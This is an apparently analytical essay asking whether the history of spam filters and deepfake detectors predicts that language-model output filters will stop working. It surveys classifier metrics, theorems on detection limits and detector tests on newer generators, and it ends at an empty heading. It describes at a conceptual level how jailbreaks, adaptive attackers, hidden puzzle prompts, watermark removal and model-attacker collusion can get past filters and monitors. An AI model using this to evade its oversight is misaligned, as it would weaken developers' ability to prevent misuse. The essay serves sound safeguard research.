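# What the record of deepfake and spam detection predicts about filtering harmful AI outputs

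## Detectors, output filters and the prediction being tested

An output filter is a classifier that checks a language model's responses, alone or together with the user's prompt, and blocks the ones it scores as harmful. AI developers rely on these filters to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious harms. Spam filters and deepfake detectors are older classifiers that do comparable work. Spam filters sort email, and deepfake detectors try to tell synthetic media (images, video, audio or text that a generative model produced or altered) from genuine material. Spammers have spent decades trying to get past the filters, image generators have kept improving, and researchers have measured how accuracy changed. Does that record give reason to expect that language model filters will stop working?

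*Email Spam Filtering*, a survey of the field (Cormack, 2008), reports a common opinion that filtering methods "become obsolete as quickly as they are invented", but does not present it as a finding. The corresponding prediction for language models is that a filter that blocks harmful answers at launch will lose its effect as models and attackers change, and that its developer will not be able to keep up.

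### What each classifier takes in and decides

A deepfake detector estimates whether a generative model made or altered an image, video, recording or text. Strictly, the word "deepfake" covers only deceptive cases, but a detector usually has only the item itself to analyze, so it looks for traces of generation, and people have to judge the intent. Engineers usually train it on genuine and synthetic items, and it learns the traces left by the generators that made the synthetic ones. Social media platforms, newsrooms, forensic examiners and identity-checking firms run detectors, but they rarely have any say over the generators.

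Cormack defines a spam filter as an automated technique for identifying spam in order to prevent its delivery. The filter uses the content of a message and often other information, such as its memory of earlier messages, blacklists, and reports from other users or mail servers. It sends suspected spam to a quarantine folder and everything else to the inbox. It may run on the recipient's computer or on a server that handles mail for many people. Recipients can report its mistakes, and many filters learn from those reports.

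An output filter examines text written by a language model. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has separate classifiers for prompts and responses, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that examines each response together with its prompt. The developer runs the filter on its own servers, between the model and the user, and can stop an answer before it is complete. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by SC Media that it may also route prompts to a safer or less capable model, or escalate a case for enforcement, where automated and human reviewers weigh its severity and any repeat behaviour.

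The recipient of a spam message that gets past a filter does not want it and can report it, but a harmful answer that gets past an output filter goes to the person who asked for it, who has every reason to keep quiet. False alarms are easier to notice with output filters. Cormack observed that email users read their quarantine folders irregularly or never, so they may never find a legitimate message that was filtered by mistake, whereas someone whose harmless question goes unanswered knows at once. The developer of an output filter will therefore tend to hear about its false alarms and not about its misses.

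### Where output filters sit among other safeguards

Developers combine output filters with other safeguards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, sorts current practice into three levels. Developers change the model itself by filtering its training data and by training it further afterwards. They control its deployment through monitoring and access restrictions, and output filters belong to this level. They also run evaluations before release to help them decide whether to release the model and how to design the other safeguards.

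OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, names four kinds of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 gave a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Alignment means training the model to behave as its developer intends. Sandboxing restricts the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards, which include output filters, assess users' requests and the model's actions and stop dangerous ones. Monitoring looks for abnormal behaviour so that staff can investigate and intervene. OpenAI stacks these layers so that when one fails, another can prevent the harm, reduce it or raise an alert.

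How much OpenAI relies on each safeguard depends on who is using the model. While a model is in research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Classifiers become a main safeguard once employees use the model for ordinary work, and they remain one after public release, alongside alignment and later investigation. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

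A harmful request to a public model may meet several obstacles in turn:

1. Access rules may keep the user away from the most dangerous capabilities, which some developers reserve for vetted professionals.
2. An input classifier may stop the prompt before the model answers.
3. The model may decline, because its developer trained it to refuse such requests.
4. The output filter may block the answer.
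5. Investigators may later connect the exchange with others, including exchanges on other accounts, and ban the user.

Real systems use these in different orders and leave some out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model include trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption", which means finding and stopping abusers after the fact. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among its tools for monitoring after launch.

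A test of one layer is weak evidence about the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should prevent, but the tests covered the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in production. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the overall failure rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and an output filter blocks 90% of harmful answers. Then 1% of harmful requests succeed if the two fail independently, but 10% succeed if whatever defeats the refusal training also defeats the filter.

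All of this applies only to models that a developer serves from its own machines, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters.

### Measuring a classifier

Most of these classifiers produce a score, for example from 0 (certainly genuine) to 1 (certainly fake). The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the target items but also raises more false alarms.

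The true-positive rate is the share of target items (fakes, spam, harmful responses) that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags. Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. For example, a classifier that flags a random 30% of everything has true-positive and false-positive rates of 30%, so its J is 0. The table gives invented counts for one detector at three thresholds, on a test set of 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine images.

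| Threshold | Fakes flagged | Genuine images flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 700 | 10 | 70% | 1% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 980 | 400 | 98% | 40% | 0.58 |

J is highest at the middle threshold, but J gives both error rates equal weight, which won't suit every operator. A platform that removes one genuine photograph in ten will soon lose its users, so it might well prefer the threshold in the top row.

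A further measure, AUC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random target item above a random legitimate one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three genuine images score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the fake has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a fake and a genuine image. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

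A detector can have a high AUC but a low J, which matters when judging how badly it has aged. Suppose that the fakes from a new generator all score between 0.3 and 0.4, while genuine images all score below 0.2. The AUC is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags nothing and J is 0. The operator can quickly fix this by moving the threshold to 0.25. If the new fakes had the same distribution of scores as genuine images, the AUC would be 0.5 and no threshold would help. The operator would then need to retrain the detector or find another method.

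All of these measures also require someone to know which items are the targets. For a minority of emails, people seriously disagree about whether they are spam, and it can be at least as hard to tell a harmful answer about chemistry from an educational one.

### When harmful items are rare

A detector can score well on a test set and still perform poorly in use, because most test sets contain a far larger share of target items than ordinary traffic does. For example, a language model might handle 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. If its output filter flags 5,000 exchanges (0.05% of traffic) and catches 90 of the harmful ones, its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is just under 0.05%, so J is about 0.90. But only 90 of the 5,000 flags, or 1.8%, are correct.

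If half the exchanges in a test set were harmful, more than 99.9% of the same filter's flags would be right. It would do just as well on a stream like email, which was overwhelmingly spam when Cormack wrote. If 9 million of the 10 million items were targets, the same two rates would produce 8.1 million correct flags and about 500 wrong ones.

Whether 1.8% is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. Withholding one answer does an innocent user little harm, and it happens in only about one legitimate exchange in 2,000. Closing an account or calling the police on the same evidence would be wrong 98 times in 100, so people or a slower, more accurate classifier should check a flag before it leads to consequences that serious. OpenAI has warned users in *Path to Astra* that the system may sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

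The rarity of harmful exchanges also limits how far a developer can lower the threshold in response to new attacks. Suppose that catching five of the ten missed exchanges meant flagging 0.5% of traffic. The filter would then raise 50,000 flags, of which 95 would be correct, and ten times as many users would run into it. And the developer doesn't know that there were 100 harmful exchanges, because the ten it missed are unmarked among nearly 10 million others. It therefore has to estimate the true-positive rate mostly from red-teaming, in which people with permission try to defeat the safeguard to measure how well it works.

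### Three causes of failure

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it now processes. Detector decay is the resulting loss of accuracy over time in a classifier that nobody updates. Detector decay can have three distinct causes.

A deepfake detector can start to miss fakes when a company releases a better image model, even if the company only wanted to give its customers better pictures. The new model leaves different or fainter traces, which a detector trained on the old ones may not recognize. The detector's true-positive rate falls while its false-positive rate stays about the same, and retraining it on examples from the new model may be enough to restore its accuracy. An output filter faces a similar problem whenever its developer upgrades the underlying model, whose harmful answers may be longer, more technical or spread over many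 actions. But that developer knows when the upgrade will happen and can test the filter beforehand, whereas the operator of a deepfake detector usually learns of a new generator when everyone else does.

Ordinary usage changes when, for example, phone makers add automatic retouching to their cameras, a bank redesigns its emails, or biologists start using a chatbot for routine lab work. Legitimate items then look less like those in the training data, and the false-positive rate rises. If the operator raises the threshold to compensate, the detector will also catch fewer fakes, spam messages or harmful requests, even though these haven't changed.

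**An attacker adapts.** In this case, someone changes their behaviour to get past the classifier. Spammers do this routinely, and Cormack made it part of the definition of spam, as communication that its senders intend to deliver despite measures to prevent it. Even a blocked attempt can help them learn about the filter. Retraining may fix the weakness an attacker has found, but the attacker can look for another, so retraining once does not solve the problem as it might with a new generator.

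How much an attacker knows about the classifier also matters. When OpenAI published some of its safety classifiers in 2025, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Fortune (2025) that sharing how defences work may cause some short-term pain but produces robust defences in the long term. That prediction depends on defenders learning faster from openness than attackers do.

Fixed test sets are a poor measure of how well a filter holds up against attackers who adapt, so the GPT-6 Astra system card reports two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts. The other uses automated attackers that read the model's answers and adjust over several turns, and it counts a defence as successful only if it holds through every attempt the attacker can make, which is a much harder standard. If a filter blocks each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent,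 it blocks all *n* of them with probability *p*ⁿ. At 90% per attempt, it has about a 12% chance of blocking 20 in a row. At 99%, the chance is about 82% for 20 attempts but 37% for 100. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula implies, and one who loses the account after the third attempt will do worse.

When a detector fails on images from a generator released after the detector was trained, the failure is evidence about generator improvement. It is much weaker evidence about what determined people could do to a filter, because nobody was trying to beat the detector. Spam is the closer parallel on this point, since spammers have always had a reason to evade filters.

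### What would count for and against the prediction

The pessimistic prediction that filters will "stop working" is interesting only if it means that they will lose their effect even though developers retrain them, adjust their thresholds and fix known weaknesses. If it means that filters lose accuracy when developers neglect them, it is a reason to budget for maintenance and not much more.

Evidence for the strong form would include deepfake detectors that fail on each new generation of fakes even after retraining on the last, with J falling towards 0 and AUC towards 0.5, and spam filters that keep up only by blocking more and more legitimate mail. For language models, the strongest evidence would be that skilled red-teamers need no more time or money to defeat a new filter than they needed for its predecessor, especially if they keep finding universal jailbreaks, which work across most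 questions in a domain.

Spam filters that stayed accurate for years with routine updates would count against the prediction, as would detectors that recovered after training on a modest number of new examples. It would also count against the prediction if each successful bypass of an output filter took more effort or money from one version to the next, but only if the false-positive rate did not rise too, because a developer can always make a filter harder to beat by blocking more of everything.

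Some evidence deserves little weight either way. One successful bypass shows only that a filter is imperfect, which nobody disputes. A high score on a fixed set of old attacks doesn't show how well a filter will catch new ones. A lack of known incidents is only mildly reassuring when the people who benefit from a miss are the least likely to report it.

The two kinds of filter also have to achieve different things. Spammers rely on volume, and Cormack estimated that a campaign can be profitable if perhaps one recipient in ten thousand responds. A filter that stops most messages therefore reduces the profit, and the few that get through do limited harm. OpenAI's framework covers single incidents that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An output filter could stay as effective over time as the best spam filter and still let through an answer that contributes to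 such an incident.

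## Theory: when detection must fail and when it need not

The strong form of the prediction holds only if detection has a limit that no maintenance can overcome. Theorists have proved several such limits, but each depends on certain assumptions, and some of those assumptions fit deepfake detectors much better than output filters.

### A sender who pays to alter messages

A common response to distribution shift is to keep retraining on recent data. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), a study of spam filtering, pointed out that methods for ordinary drift let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier. Spammers, however, adapt to the filter. If it penalizes the word "free", they drop the word for that reason, and a method that treats this as drift can respond only after it has happened.

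They therefore modelled spam filtering as a game. The filter's designer gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake, and loses more from blocking legitimate mail than from letting spam through. The spammer gains when a message reaches the inbox but loses something with each change to the message. The spammer should therefore disguise a message only if the disguise works and the gain exceeds the loss from the changes.

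In their experiments, a delivered message was worth 20 units to the spammer, and in the simplest version each added word subtracted 1 unit. The filter used naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the scores. Suppose a message scores 9 points above the threshold, and the most innocent-looking words available each lower the score by 0.6 points. The spammer needs to add 15 words, which leaves a gain of 5 units. A message 15 points above the threshold would need 25 words, which would take away more than delivery is worth, so the spammer leaves the message unchanged and the filter blocks it.

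The designer can do the same calculation. For each incoming message, the adversary-aware filter estimates the probability that a spammer made it by disguising a more obvious piece of spam with as little effort as possible. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the simulated spammer altered them and all 481 afterwards. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the altered messages and wrongly flagged no legitimate mail. In another test, the spammer swapped words for synonyms, and the ordinary filter missed 408 messages while the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

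This recovery depends on generous assumptions. Both sides know each other's costs and gains, the designer has training data that nobody has tampered with, and the spammer wrongly believes that the filter is still the ordinary one. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the word-adding game for many rounds, and it never settled. Words that spammers added began to look like spam, so spammers dropped them, and after a while the same words looked innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels but did not decline over time, and the adversary-aware version beat the ordinary one every time. They still expected that people would have to step in regularly, because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable.

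The game gives good reason to expect that a filter will need continual updates, but not that the updates will stop working. It also suggests that a developer can protect an output filter by making attempts to evade it harder, for example by closing accounts. That may deter a spammer, but not someone who wants help with a weapon and is willing to work for months to get one answer.

### How far human and machine output overlap

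Even a designer who could predict every move by the other side would fail if the items themselves carried too little information. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a ceiling on the performance of any detector of AI-written text. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. If *h*(*x*) is the probability that a person writes text *x*, and *m*(*x*) is the probability that the model writes it, then

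TV = ½ Σ |*m*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

For example, suppose there are only three possible texts. People write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a model writes them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and TV is half their sum, or 0.2. A detector that flags only the third text has a true-positive rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 20%, so its Youden's J is 0.2. This equals TV, which is the highest J any detector can reach.

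The ceiling on AUC follows from this. At any threshold, the true-positive rate is at most the false-positive rate plus TV, and it can never exceed 1. Averaging that limit over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
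| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |

The last column matters more to most operators. When the best possible detector has an AUC of 0.875, a platform that tolerates false alarms on 1% of genuine items would still miss about half the fakes.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it covers images and sound as well as text. The pessimistic conclusion also requires that TV fall as generators improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this premise intuitive, but acknowledge that the true TV between realistic collections of text is extremely hard to estimate from a finite sample. They offer two pieces of evidence. In a toy language with sequences three tokens long, where they could calculate TV exactly, larger neural networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups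 and replacing each token with its group. Larger models again had lower TV.

This is weak evidence for a claim about today's models. Sorting words into five groups discards most of the information, so the true distance may be much larger than the estimates. Developers now train chatbots to be helpful and to refuse some requests, which isn't the same as training them to imitate people. A developer can also raise TV by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. But attackers can partly undo this. Sadasivan and colleagues reduced one watermark detector's true-positive rate from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

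### Many samples from one source

The ceiling applies to a detector that judges one item at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator often has many items from the same source, such as all the posts from one social media account, so small differences between human and AI text add up.

Suppose a phrase appears in 45% of posts by people and 55% of posts by a model, and the posts are otherwise identical. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of post is 0.1. With one post, a detector that looks for the phrase has an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. With 100 independent posts from each account, it can count how many contain the phrase. The count averages 45 for people and 55 for the model, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the AUC rises to about 0.92.

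Chakraborty and colleagues give a general formula for the number of samples needed, which grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC)).

Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula gives about 230 samples for an AUC of 0.9 when TV is 0.1, and about 23,000 when TV is 0.01. Samples that depend on one another, such as several sentences on the same topic, carry less new information, so the detector needs more of them. If the two distributions are identical, no number of samples helps, but the researchers think this is unlikely because people write in such varied ways.

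In one experiment, giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. In other tests, the AUC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the text got longer. Rewriting the machine text to disguise it reduced one detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer texts.

The two theorems are compatible, and which one matters depends on how many independent samples the operator has. A social network can examine hundreds of posts from an account it suspects is a bot. A newsroom with one anonymous photograph has only one sample, and the frames of a single video resemble each other too closely to count as independent. The reply also assumes that the samples are either all human-made or all generated, which is false for a person who writes most of their own posts and generates a few.

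### Questions that no program can always answer

An output filter has to work out what a text means or would do, which can be much harder than reading it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) used Rice's theorem in *LLM Censorship* to argue that no filter can do this perfectly. The theorem states that no program can correctly determine for every program whether that program has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do.

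Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program will ever do something harmful. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P in isolation and does something harmful if P finishes. The filter's result for the new program would show whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the filter cannot exist. Since language models can write programs, no filter can be right about everything they might write.

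Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this proof does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and give answers of limited length, so they added an argument that covers short answers. The harm a text can do depends partly on what its recipient can recover from it, which the filter cannot check. If a model can follow any instruction about how to express its answers, a filter that accounts for everything a recipient might recover must permit every answer or none. This result applies only to filters that examine the answer alone, so it does not cover the exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which also examines the prompt. But Glukhov and colleagues warn that harmless answers can add up to something harmful, which is a problem for any filter that examines each answer separately. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, using access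 controls and user monitoring as well as filters.

More recently, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examined how far such results extend. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. For a model that could produce any text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A ban on a list of phrases meets this condition, but a ban on all programs that would ever perform a certain action does not, so any filter for it will be wrong about infinitely many outputs.

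Infinitely many outputs can still have a negligible chance of occurring, so this result is less serious than it sounds. Amer and colleagues show that their theorem sets no minimum error rate. For any fixed distribution of outputs, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. If answers have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, because the number of possible answers is finite and the filter could check each answer against a complete list of the forbidden ones. The obstacle is then practical, since nobody could write that list.

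A filter with a low average error rate can still allow large losses if attackers choose the outputs. If one use in a million is an attack, one attack in a hundred succeeds, and each success causes $10 million of damage, the expected loss is at least 10 cents per use, however well the filter handles everyone else. Amer and colleagues therefore want policies to specify a tolerated error rate and the conditions of use and type of attacker it assumes.

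They also identify a case in which perfect enforcement is possible. No filter can always determine from a program's text whether the program will delete a file. But a monitor that checks every action as the program runs, and can stop any of them, can prevent every deletion. Such a monitor is useful for AI agents that act on a developer's own systems. It doesn't help when the information itself is harmful, because someone who has read a dangerous answer already has the information.

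### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter might exist in principle but take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) investigated this possibility using time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a long series of steps to solve, even with many computers working at once. In the best-known version, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes whose product is *n*, and can use them to skip most of the work.

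Ball and colleagues proved that, if time-lock puzzles exist, someone could build a language model and a supply of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model could tell apart from innocent ones. Each harmful prompt hides its request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The proof also requires innocent prompts to be varied enough for the harmful ones to blend in with them.

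The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic in many cases, because developers want filters to be fast and use little compute. Ball and colleagues add that anyone with a trusted filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead of the model. A bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns a specially built model, whose behaviour they accept may be contrived, so it doesn't establish that any existing model can be exploited this way. They also proved versions in which the filter fails even with any feasible amount of computing time, but in these the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. These versions would matter if a model were itself trying to evade oversight, but much less if an ordinary user were trying to misuse it.

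Their theorem about output filters does not require the filter to be weaker than the model. They show that for any model there could be another of similar speed whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But the proof makes a different strong assumption, that neither the model nor the filter can look up how harmful an answer is. In the construction, the harm depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden in the text.

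Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. They are more concerned about harm that is hard to recognize, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. Dangerous technical help falls in between. Experts may disagree about a borderline answer on chemistry, but they can recognize a complete set of instructions for a weapon without waiting for the consequences.

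Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, claim that real filters leave a "harm floor", a rate of harmful answers that stays above zero however much they filter. They argue that because safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times will let some through. To test this, they had filters sample several answers to each adversarial prompt and return the one that looked safest. The table gives the share of their simplest filter's returned answers that they counted as harmful.

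| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

These results are weak evidence for a floor. The rate for the largest model fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, and it may well have kept falling with more queries. One of the theorems gives a minimum that is inversely proportional to the number of queries, so it approaches zero as that number grows. The filters also had to return one of the sampled answers, whereas a deployed output filter can withhold them all. Dutt and colleagues used keywords both to score the answers and to decide which were harmful, so their filters were far cruder than the classifiers that large developers use.

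Ball and colleagues conclude more narrowly that filters outside the model's internals cannot guarantee safety. This does not rule out filters that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt and writes an answer. Activation probes do this, and according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they need little compute because they reuse features the model has already computed. The argument about weak prompt filters would not apply to them either. If a model has to solve a puzzle to find a hidden request, its activations must represent the request somewhere once it has solved the puzzle, and a probe might detect it without repeating the work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that such monitors can be harder to bypass than text-only filters because they are tied to the model's own computation.

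A probe can still be unreliable even if one impossibility proof does not apply to it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) discusses a separate cryptographic result that some kinds of model cannot be defended against certain hidden backdoors. The result assumes that someone deliberately engineered the backdoor, and the paper's suggestion that ordinary safety training could produce a similar effect by accident is a hypothesis. Probes also can't detect harm that the model has not represented, such as the unforeseen consequences of a plan.

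### Detecting origin and detecting harmful content

The TV bound also applies to distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones, but with very different consequences. A person and a model can both write "Thanks, see you on Tuesday", and a detector can't tell from the sentence alone which of them wrote it. If models get better at imitating people, more of their output will be like this, so TV will fall, and the ceiling on any detector's AUC will fall too. But if harmfulness depends only on what an answer contains, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, no answer can be both harmful and harmless. The two distributions then have no overlap, so TV is 1 and the ceiling on AUC is also 1, however well the model writes.

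Some harmful and harmless outputs still overlap when harm depends on facts outside the text. The same explanation of a software flaw can help one person fix it and another exploit it. No classifier can distinguish these two cases from the explanation alone. The developer can block the explanation for both people, allow it for both, or find out more about who is asking.

Better models can still make filtering harder in other ways. They may follow more elaborate instructions for disguising an answer, or produce plans whose dangers even experts struggle to see. But a developer can also build its filter from the better model, which helps the filter interpret answers more accurately. By contrast, a more capable deepfake detector doesn't help if a generator stops leaving traces, because the detector cannot find information that isn't in the image.

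## Controlled tests of synthetic-media detectors on newer generators

The total variation bound is a problem for detectors only if generated material keeps getting closer to genuine material. Researchers can measure how much worse detectors have done on newer generators so far by sorting generators by release date, training a detector on the older ones and testing it on the newer ones. Many tests ignore release dates when choosing which generators to hold out, so a detector may be trained on output from a 2024 model and tested on output from a 2021 model. Such a test is weak evidence of how well the detector will catch next year's fakes.

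A forward-in-time test can measure a detector's accuracy on generators released after its last update, and its accuracy after retraining on those generators. If accuracy before retraining is close to chance at every step, retraining never prepares the detector for the next generator, as the pessimistic prediction implies. If accuracy after retraining is high and retraining takes few resources, the operator can at least keep up with new generators.

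### Near-chance results on future datasets

Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, simulated nearly seven years of maintaining a detector. They ordered six public datasets by release date, from face-swapped videos published in 2018 to a 2024 collection of images that the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion made from scratch. In each simulated month, the detector trained on a small sample, drawn mostly from the most recent datasets, as if its operator had collected fakes from social media.

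More than 600 simulations tested four lightweight models and eight updating strategies. The simplest strategy trained only on the new sample. Others mixed in stored examples from earlier datasets, or discouraged changes to the parameters that mattered most for those datasets. The best combination had a mean AUC of 0.915 on the datasets released so far. Every combination of model, strategy and sample size averaged between 0.47 and 0.57 on datasets still to come.

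Fontana and colleagues concluded that each generator leaves a unique signature that does not carry over to other generators, so no detector can keep working without updates. The best AUC on the next dataset was 0.594, or 0.094 above guessing, and they estimated that this margin shrank to an average of 54% of its size with each further dataset. At that rate, the expected AUC three datasets later is 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54³, or about 0.515. The 54% is a shaky estimate because it comes from dividing one margin close to zero by another.

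The six datasets are also too few and too dissimilar to establish the hypothesis. The early ones contain altered faces, while the last two contain whole images of everyday scenes and objects, so the detectors faced a new task as well as a new generator. The last two both include images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the generator alone determined the signature, a detector trained on the fifth dataset should have recognized fakes in the sixth. But the best result for any pair of consecutive datasets, including this one, was 0.594. Either the detectors had too little training on the fifth dataset, or they relied on other features of the datasets, such as subject matter or image quality.

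### Better results with more similar data

A larger experiment suggests that the models' small size is at most part of the reason for the near-chance scores. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) used AI-GenBench, a benchmark that orders 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date and divides them into nine groups of four. They trained the detector on the first group and tested it on the second, then trained it on the first two and tested it on the third, and so on.

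With standard settings, the four tested models had average AUCs of 0.851 to 0.946 on the next group. The lightweight EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.888. It had about 32,000 new images at each step, half of them fake, whereas the detectors in the seven-year simulation had at most 64,000 in total. The task also stayed the same throughout, since every fake was a wholly generated image.

Ordinary engineering choices noticeably improved the scores. Compressing the training images several times, as social media platforms do, raised the average across the four models from 0.901 to 0.933. Training for four passes over the data instead of one raised it to 0.937. Pellegrini and colleagues combined the best settings with their strongest model and reached 0.974. That figure may be slightly too high, because they chose the settings by their scores on the same benchmark. An average over eight steps can also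 obscure a low score on one of them, and they cite earlier work that found a significant drop when generators changed architecture.

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on more recent generators in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*. They built their detector, FOX, by lightly adjusting DINOv3, a large vision model that had learned general features from unlabelled images. They kept the version saved during training that scored best on Chameleon, a separate collection of genuine and generated images. They also retrained four rival detectors on the same training data as FOX. The table gives mean AUCs on generators absent from that data.

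| Detector | All 33 generators | 21 released after June 2024 | 14 released after December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 0.822 | 0.827 | 0.825 |
| RINE | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.837 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.856 |
| B-Free | 0.916 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| FOX | 0.961 | 0.948 | 0.934 |

Four of the five detectors did worse on the newest generators than on the full set, but only by 0.02 to 0.06. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that signatures never carry over from one generator to another. More than 98% of the fake training images came from a single generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet all five detectors did far better than chance on 33 other generators.

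Most, but not all, of the 14 generators tested are newer than the training data. The December 2024 cut-off is the date when Chameleon became public, but the training data include images from GPT-Image-1, which OpenAI released in 2025.

The averages also hide one near-total failure, on images from FLUX.2 Klein, where FOX had an AUC of 0.536. DeFake, a detector from 2023, scored 0.865 on the same images without any retraining. The images therefore still differed detectably from the genuine ones in the test, but FOX had not learned to use the difference. The signature hypothesis may be roughly right about a few generators, but it describes most of them poorly.

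### When only the threshold is wrong

In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on human paintings and on images from two older models, then tested them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a different architecture. They wrote the prompts from descriptions of real paintings, so that subject and style stayed much the same while the generator changed. They chose each detector's threshold before the test and did not adjust it.

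The best detector's true-positive rate fell from 99.7% to 56.8%, while its false-positive rate stayed at 0.2 to 0.3%. Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, therefore dropped from 0.99 to 0.57. The detector's AUC fell only from almost exactly 1 to 0.966, so much of the lost detection was due to the threshold.

The formula that links TV to the highest possible AUC also links a detector's best J to its AUC, and it implies that this detector has a J of at least 0.74 at some threshold. An operator could recover some of the loss without any examples from the new generator by lowering the threshold until, say, 1% of genuine paintings are falsely flagged. Lowering the threshold would help the weakest of the five detectors less, because its AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.796.

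FOX had a similar problem with Adobe's Firefly, with an AUC of 0.900 but an accuracy of only 58.7% at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Retraining can also cause such errors. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DECODE* that as a detector learned new generators, its accuracy on an older one fell even though its AUC stayed high. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by refitting the detector's final layer on stored examples.

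### Detectors trained on a different kind of fake

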